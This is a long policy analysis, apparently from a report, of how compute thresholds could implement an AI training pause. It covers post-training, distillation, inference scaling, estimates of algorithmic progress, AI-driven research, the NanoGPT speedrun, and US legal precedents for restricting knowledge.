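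These replies seem right about the existing laws, but they are harder to apply to a pause. A developer whose harmless model crosses a reporting threshold only has to fill in some forms, whereas a ban would stop the model from being built, so nobody would find out that it was harmless. Heim and Koessler say that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. But people who want a pause for safety tend to prefer a lower threshold, to leave a margin for error. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

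The best answer for supporters of a ban is that a compute limit lets a regulator act before a model has uncontrollable abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a pause based on compute, makes this argument, though it also calls compute an indirect proxy. Someone who thinks that a single training run could end in disaster cannot accept a system that waits for test results, and so has a good reason to ban some runs on compute alone. But such a ban does not make the runs below the line any safer, and a pause has to address those as well.

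The EU AI Act provides for cases where its training compute threshold covers too much or too little. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model does not pose the risks the law is meant to address, and the European Commission can bring in a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its reach. A pause could include a similar exemption, for instance by letting a developer show that a large weather model will only ever forecast weather. The power to add smaller models would be harder to copy, because the Commission can judge a model's abilities only after someone has trained it.

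Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models. This could work for reporting. But under a ban, nobody could lawfully build the models at the top, so the next year's percentage would apply to a weaker group. The limit would keep falling, whether or not the remaining models were dangerous. A fixed limit that officials review would avoid this problem, though they would have to account for better methods needing less compute.

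### Post-training and distillation

A compute limit also needs a rule for which computing counts as training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They wrote in 2024 that later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% for the language models they knew of. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they did not expect it to advance a model by several generations. The introductory text of the EU AI Act instead counts all computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

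Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on it for R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. That was 3.75% of the pre-training compute. The finished version, R1, reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *LLMs4All*. If operations increased in proportion to chip-hours, the total rose from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even under a rule that counted all training compute, R1-Zero would have remained at about a third of the EU threshold.

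Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to training results and estimated that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute. If this extrapolation holds for the largest models, a limit on pre-training alone would leave out an increasing part of training compute. A drafter could count both stages, or give post-training its own lower limit. The draft treaty with the 16-chip rule sets a post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, which R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have slightly exceeded.

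Counting compute from both initial training and post-training creates a problem when different developers carry out the two stages. People can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published, and train it further. If the rule adds the original compute to theirs, a student who spends an afternoon adjusting a model trained above the threshold breaks the rule. If it counts only the new compute, several developers can take turns improving one model while each stays below the limit. A separate limit on post-training would allow the student's small changes, but it would restrict the group only if it counted all the post-training compute that anyone had added to the same model.

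Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, lets a developer leave most of the compute behind a model uncounted. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a large "teacher" model whose answers train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU could still classify the student by its abilities, but a ban based only on compute would not cover it. Many capable teachers would already exist when a pause began. A drafter could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but only if it is possible to tell where the student's training data came from.

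Training a student only to imitate its teacher spreads an existing ability without advancing the most capable systems. But a developer can first let the teacher work on each problem for much longer than usual, then train the student on the best answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at the board game Go by repeating such a cycle. The model guided a search that looked many moves ahead, learned to predict the results, then searched again from a better starting point. Ord thinks a similar cycle might produce explosive growth in language models' abilities.

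### Inference compute

The largest gap in a training threshold is the computing that happens after release. Ord starts from studies suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. He condenses this into a rule of thumb in which an "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

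By this rule, ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as five times more pre-training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold now in law, and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. The studies he cites support values from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0.7, which would put the result anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

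Extra inference helps most where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. But Ord reports that these limits were moving quickly, as OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. He was writing when pre-training seemed to have stalled at about the size of GPT-4. Models have since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that developers kept increasing training as well, so a training threshold is still relevant.

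*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary code do not mention inference. Whether the Act's wording could be stretched to cover it is open to interpretation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the Act counts compute used for a model's training, which may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities. The Act's introductory text probably covers reinforcement learning before release, but it is hard to read it as covering the time a model spends answering a customer's question.

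*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance, but adding it to the total that a limit counts would be difficult. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) explains that it is unclear where a single run begins and ends, because several people can run parts of the same task in parallel and one AI agent can save its results for another to use later. Some systems also keep learning while they work, which blurs the line between inference and training. Ord's more basic objection is that an inference threshold would identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous models, as a training threshold does, so the same model would move in and out of the rule depending on how much inference compute someone used.

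Ord suggests a compromise that still applies the rule to models. It would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if its developer had trained it to make good use of extra inference. This would have covered DeepSeek's R1. But an official would have to judge which training methods count, and a compute threshold was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

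Another option is to supervise models while they run. Ansari examines 20 ways to do this and finds that companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. None is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself, and they are much less effective when people run models on their own computers.

A limit on chips does affect inference, because running a model takes chips too, but its effect depends on the number of questions. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, at two operations per parameter for each token. Ten thousand times as much reasoning on the same question takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. Eight H100s with enough memory for the model could do that in about 40 minutes at the speed assumed for training, or in some hours at a lower speed. Doing this for a million questions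 would take 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3's training took, and would occupy 1,000 chips for seven months. A chip limit could therefore prevent people from using this much reasoning on many questions, but it could not stop a small group from using it on a single problem, such as how to train the next model with less compute.

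## What continues to improve under a limit on scale

A limit on training compute caps the number of operations a developer may use, but better methods let the developer get more out of each one. Researchers measure the combined effect as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the factor by which efficiency has improved since a chosen starting date. If new methods halve the operations needed to reach a given ability, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. How much a pause limited to scale can achieve depends largely on how fast effective compute keeps growing under the limit.

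### How much time a lower limit buys

Suppose a law caps every training run at C operations, and methods become g times as efficient each year. After t years, the effective compute of the largest legal run is

E(t) = C × gᵗ

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would, after two years, allow a model as good as one that needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the law took effect.

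The same formula gives the value of a stricter cap. If the cap is C/10 instead of C, developers have to wait until methods are ten times as efficient before they can build what the looser cap would have allowed at once. That happens when gᵗ = 10, so the delay in years is

t = ln 10 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A hundredfold cut buys twice as much time as a tenfold cut. To stop effective compute from growing at all, officials would have to divide the cap by g every year. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to 60, and the choice makes an enormous difference.

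| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Delay from a tenfold lower cap | Yearly cut that holds effective compute constant | A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP after five years of such cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 67% | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 83% | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 94% | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 98% | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

An H100 running at its practical speed would need about three years to use up the cap in the top row and about half a minute to use up the cap in the bottom row. The bottom row is not a forecast, because methods almost certainly can't improve 60-fold a year for five years. But even at the slower rates, the cap would fall within a few years to a level that small, unmonitored groups of chips could reach. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that limits on compute will eventually become infeasible if methods keep improving at their past pace.

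A cap would still slow progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors to estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater spending on hardware and 3 for better methods. A cap that froze training compute would remove the first two factors, so a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 2.1 years instead of about one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which would make the cap's effect slightly larger. In either case, a freeze would cut the speed of progress by half or a little more if methods kept improving as before.

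### How researchers estimate the gain

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The tests measured how well each model predicted two standard collections of text. They started from an existing formula for a model's prediction error:

error = floor + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

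Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the floor is the error that no model can remove. *Algorithmic progress in language models* replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a newer model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The best-fitting growth rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3).

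This fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author co-wrote the 2024 paper, reports an objection that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, and calls the objection potentially devastating. The data also stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they leave out reasoning models. However, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists two other estimates alongside the 2024 paper's figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, and other researchers derived a threefold estimate from falling prices for using models.

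For the sixfold estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To measure k, they needed models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe, and they had enough data on only three families: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, an improvement worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute. Each family contained four models, so an estimate about the whole industry rests on 12 models from one company. The Llama 3.1 models alone would give a yearly gain of 20, while the other two families give 4 and 5. With statistical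 error included, the range is 1 to 50.

The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The post used an index that averages ten benchmarks and found the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of the index. This minimum fell over time, and a line fitted to the points gave a yearly rate for each level. The median rate was 16×, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60×. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which shows how unreliable a line fitted to a handful of models can be. The author forecast a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true value would lie between 2× and 200×.

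MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. Catch-up progress is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible, may have read how somebody else reached it, and can distil a stronger model. MIRI's estimate includes distilled models, which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude in their 2025 paper. MIRI also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute came from using more compute for inference.

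One critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed its high estimates to two models widely thought to have wasted compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The critic also suspected that newer models score well partly because their developers prepare them for the benchmarks. The critic and the author disagreed less about future progress than about the method. When asked for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold within a year.

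The catch-up figures are useful for estimating when others will be able to rebuild today's best models under a cap. The lower figures are more relevant to how far the best permitted models will get beyond today's. Epoch AI's best guess, which counts post-training, is tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. At that rate, progress would offset a tenfold cut in the cap in one year, but across the range it could take as little as seven months or more than three years.

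### Who benefits when methods improve

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had also improved. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model than before. Small developers therefore reach the performance that the leaders used to have, while the leaders' own models improve further.

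Under this model, the largest investors develop dangerous abilities first, and others develop them later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time, by supervising a few large companies. The delay before other developers catch up gives society a chance to prepare defences.

A cap would change this pattern, because anyone who could afford the largest legal run could use as much compute as the richest company. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000, which many organisations could pay. As methods improved, these organisations could all build better models at roughly the same time. If one of them discovered a dangerous ability in its model, others might soon have models with the same ability, so there would be less warning than a clear leader now provides.

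Secret methods would preserve some of the gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its improvements secret, which slows the others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the gains of the best models in its data came mainly from compute, which had risen nearly 5,000-fold. It also found that shared progress and private methods mattered much more for small, efficient models. A strict cap would make every new model comparatively small, so a company's private methods might become its main advantage. The company would then have a stronger reason to keep them secret, including from regulators.

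### What it takes to develop a new method

The delay formula assumes that g stays the same after a cap takes effect. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might slow the improvement of methods too.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), also at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

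Some very important ideas needed little computation and little hardware. The Transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all current language models are based, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s could repeat all the published experiments in about three and a half hours. Other innovations needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, in several cases because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check whether the answers would change.

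Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have stayed within various caps. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

His count leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that ideas hold up in larger models, so the innovations took more compute than he counted. It also leaves out post-training and whatever the most secretive companies have developed. But these researchers had no cap on compute. With less of it, they could have stopped unpromising experiments sooner or run the same experiments for longer on fewer chips.

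Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount used has also been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will use 10²⁴ FLOP, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might then slow research. But researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, so the trend doesn't prove that innovations need more compute than before.

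Barnett's caps limit the total operations someone may use in a given period, or the total hardware they may own. The legal thresholds described earlier apply to single training runs. A ban at such a threshold would restrict research much less, because a developer could still run any number of smaller experiments.

### Gains that depend on scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, so the half that would remain possible under a cap might account for nearly all of the gains or hardly any. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each innovation's contribution. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

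Most of the changes they tested made training less than twice as efficient, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer, but all the changes together achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

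To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly high error it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a lower error it needed 29 times less. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical for notable models in 2023, and estimated the gains at that scale:

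| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 |
| From the "Kaplan" to the "Chinchilla" recipe | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The two recipes are rules for dividing compute between parameters and text. Researchers who followed the Kaplan recipe of 2020 used relatively little text as their models grew. The Chinchilla recipe of 2022 corrected this by increasing parameters and text equally. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the change of recipe account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, many small improvements the experiments missed, or errors in either estimate.

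If this is right, part of the measured progress in methods came from growing compute. A company that never changed its modern Transformer design but trained it with more compute each year, at the historical rate, would see its advantage over the LSTM rise by about 63% a year without any new ideas. Measured against an older Transformer, the same models would show no progress in methods. Under a cap, this part of the growth would stop. As a rough illustration, if measured efficiency triples each year and growing scale contributes a factor of 1.63, new ideas contribute only a factor of 1.8. Better methods would then take 3.8 years to offset a tenfold cut in the cap, instead of 2.1.

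A cap could also lead researchers to discard good ideas, because a method that will be valuable in large models may look unremarkable in small ones, or even worse than the existing method. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in methods.

The study's largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. The results in the table therefore depend on a trend continuing for four or five more powers of ten, an assumption Epoch AI calls heroic. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The experiments didn't test the effect of changes in data, which Epoch AI thinks may be the source of most progress, and the study covers only the period before reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard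 to explain if most gains need scale.

Barnett and Gundlach measured different things, so they appear to disagree about whether a cap would slow research much. Both studies include the Transformer. Its inventors needed only eight chips to develop it, but most of its benefit appeared when companies used thousands. Under a strict cap, researchers could keep finding ideas like this, but they might not recognise their value and could not make full use of them.

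The level of the cap matters too. Eight H100s running for a year can perform about 10²³ FLOP, nearly eight times the amount in Gundlach's estimate for 2023. Even a cap at that level would let developers keep most of the benefit that Transformers had brought by 2023, though they would lose its further growth.

MIRI's figures are evidence that methods also improve without scale, since they track models that reached the same score with less and less compute. But some of those models probably learned from larger ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. After a cap, developers could still use existing large models as teachers, but they couldn't lawfully train larger ones. Catch-up progress might therefore continue quickly for a few years and then slow.

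### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A company barred from training larger models could spend the money on more researchers. This would help if careful thought can replace experiments, for example by showing which ones are unnecessary. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between researchers and compute is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add little without more chips.

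Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which suggested that compute and staff could easily substitute for each other.

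They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grow, each useful experiment takes more computing power, so a company with more chips may still run fewer experiments. This version gave an estimate of -0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

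The data, 27 observations from four companies, are too few to settle which version is correct. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was off by the same factor every year, the elasticity would not change, but the true ratio may well have changed over a decade.

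In the second version, the number of useful experiments is roughly research compute divided by the compute used to train the largest model. If a law limits the size of a training run but lets companies keep buying chips, research compute can grow while the largest model stays the same size. Companies can then run more useful experiments, so the limit might relieve the shortage of experiments that had been slowing research. A limit on chips, or on all the computing operations a company performs, would avoid this.

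### AI systems that do research

AI systems could supply the extra researchers. How many a company can run depends on its inference compute and the efficiency of its models, so a better method can increase the number of researchers looking for the next one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Greater efficiency provides more AI research from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper also accounts for duplicated work, so doubling the amount of parallel research less than doubles progress.

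Cunningham and colleagues work out when such a loop would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in training compute or human staff. They express each link as an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The condition is

(effect of existing efficiency on new improvements) + (effect of AI ability on new improvements × effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

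The first term is usually well below 1, because the easiest improvements come first. If the total is also below 1, the yearly gain g shrinks over time unless companies add researchers or compute, and if it is above 1, g rises. The delay formula assumes a constant g, which requires either a total of exactly 1 or a steady increase in research effort. The leading companies have provided that increase, growing their total staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

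Cunningham and colleagues assess where the loop stands now using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score based on the same method as the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues. They calculate that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From engineers' reported speed-ups, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They describe this as a rough calculation and think the figure has been rising.

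AI already seems to do much of the work at the laboratories, though the evidence is all self-reported. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. This evidence shows how much of the work AI does, which may be very different from how much it speeds up research.

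Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why a speed-up might not last. AI may be good at improving only some parts of training, such as code whose speed a computer can measure automatically. Once those parts are fast, the others limit further gains. Some improvements also have a limit, because software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Whitfill and Wu mention a modest early success, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. And if methods have improved mainly because training runs kept growing, a cap would hold back AI systems doing research just as it would human researchers.

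A pause that capped only training runs would not limit the number of AI models doing research. Companies could use the chips they had bought for larger training runs to run more copies of their existing models, and have those copies work on making the permitted runs more efficient.

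## Why small advances in method are hard to regulate

A trick that makes training 2% more efficient looks harmless. But gains in efficiency multiply, so n improvements of the same size r give

total gain = (1 + r)ⁿ

and the number needed for a tenfold gain is

n = ln 10 / ln(1 + r)

About 116 improvements of 2% each, or about 47 of 5%, compound to a tenfold gain in training efficiency. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would then permit a model that used to need 10²⁶, even though an official who read the papers one at a time would have found none of them dangerous.

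The formula assumes that improvements keep their full value when combined, but often they don't, as the overlapping gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed. A better test is a real series of improvements, each measured with all the earlier ones already in place.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million active parameters, about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and it has to reach a fixed prediction error on a standard collection of web text. Contestants use one machine with eight H100 GPUs and can change almost anything except the data.

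METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they made training 31 times as fast, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. On average, each record made training about 4.6% faster. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a further cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* reproduces the list of early records. Some of them show how varied the changes were:

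| Change | Training time afterwards | Gain in speed over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model design and better-tuned settings | 31.4 minutes | 43% |
| Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters | 24.9 minutes | 26% |
| Upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard programming library | 12.0 minutes | 9% |
| Separate tables for reading and writing tokens | 10.8 minutes | 11% |
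| Less precise numbers for intermediate results | 7.8 minutes | 5% |
| Extra connections between layers and a doubled learning rate | 7.23 minutes | 8% |

Later gains were often smaller. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by changing how the chips load data from memory and by avoiding repeated calculations. Two earlier AI systems had gained 0.9% and 1.3%.

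METR also used an AI model to help sort the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known technique, produced a gain of about 21-fold. Deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5, bringing the total to 31-fold. One contributor made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released library.

The contest exaggerates how fast methods improve, because it started from an old design and many early records applied research that others had already published. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a co-author of the Gundlach paper, instead measures progress from the original GPT-2 in 2019 and estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, better methods would take almost five years to offset a tenfold cut in a compute cap.

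The post also found no improvement from the contest whose advantage clearly grows with scale, as the Transformer's does, so gains like these could continue under a cap. Some of the tricks probably work only in small models, as the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, accepts, but others carry over to larger ones. In October 2024, when the speedrun was roughly three and a half times as fast as at the start, Jordan applied its methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They cut the cost of matching GPT-2 on one test from $576 to $233. Developers later used Muon to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

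### Where a rule about methods runs into trouble

This list of records has no obvious place to draw a legal line. A law could ban improvements above a certain size, such as 5%, but the average record would fall below that, and a researcher with a 30% gain could often release it in pieces. Officials would also struggle to measure an improvement's size, because training involves chance and two runs of the same program end slightly differently. Banning certain kinds of work instead would not help much. Installing a newer version of PyTorch gained 9%, and hardly anyone would call that research. Station, one of the AI systems with a record, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. It would be absurd for a law to forbid people to fix such a bug.

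Small advances in method can add up to a large one, even if each stays under a legal limit. Laws often use arbitrary limits, and a speed limit works well enough even though 51 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than 50. But a driver who stays just under the speed limit every day doesn't get faster over the year, while research methods can keep improving through small steps.

Officials would also have to judge ideas before anyone knew how important they were. The Transformer's inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better translation system, trained on eight chips. A reviewer looking for dangerous AI would have had little reason to stop it. Even in hindsight, estimates of its value differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or about two years of average progress, while Gundlach and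 colleagues give a figure of 352-fold. Muon began even more modestly, since its developers worked out several of its details in an earlier contest to train a small image-recognition program.

People who follow the research closely can also misjudge how much improvement is left. After the speedrun's time had fallen 15-fold in about eight months, some observers thought the contest was over. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the further improvement that followed. Regulators could avoid some of this guesswork by waiting until a developer wants to use a method in a large training run. But by then the method would probably be public, and anyone could use it in smaller runs.

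The same improvements also have ordinary benefits. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, whereas a slightly better model cost about $73 by early 2026. Cheaper hardware explains part of the drop, but many of the better methods came from the speedrun. They help students, small companies, and safety researchers who need to train many models on a small budget. A ban might still be enforceable, but it would sacrifice some of these benefits, and everyone who gains from cheap training would have a reason to ask for an exemption.

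Small experiments are also hard to detect from outside. Assuming an H100's practical speed, the 1.43-minute record run used about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring of training would begin under the MIRI draft. But this excludes failed runs, and the search for a new record can take far more compute than the record run.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which two AI agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The experiment took roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, but sixteen H100s could repeat it in about five weeks, so anyone monitoring only large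 data centres would miss it.

Finally, the value of an idea depends on what others combine it with. Prime Intellect's agents set their records largely by combining methods that people had published. When the company required them to find new ideas, none of the ideas improved the result. At one stage they gained about 20 steps by removing counterproductive parts and readjusting the settings. A reviewer would therefore have to guess how a method will work alongside every other method, including ones nobody has invented yet. However, a law that reduced the supply of ideas would slow down the people who combine them.

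### Legal ways to control knowledge

A ban could list forbidden topics. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which automatically restricts information about making nuclear weapons, even if a private citizen works it out independently. This "born secret" doctrine, as lawyers call it, suits a subject that few people have an innocent reason to study in detail. A similar law on how to train general-purpose models would cover university courses and a large part of the software industry. A shorter list, such as one limited to ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, might be workable. But researchers could move to unlisted topics, so someone would have to keep adding to the list.

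It is also unclear whether a law like this would survive in an American court. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment.

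The government can also impose secrecy on individual inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an agency that sees a threat to national security in a patent application can forbid the inventor to publish the invention or even use it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the power depends on the inventor applying for a patent. A speedrun contestant posts the code without applying for one, and a company can keep a method to itself. A secrecy order for AI would need some other trigger, such as a duty to report discoveries.

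Review before publication would reach more of the research, and the United States tried something close to it with encryption. Until 1996, the State Department treated encryption software as a kind of weapon, and people needed a licence to export it. Posting a program on the internet could count as an export. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the decision never became a binding precedent. Still, it suggests that courts might strike down a law requiring researchers to get permission before publishing training code.

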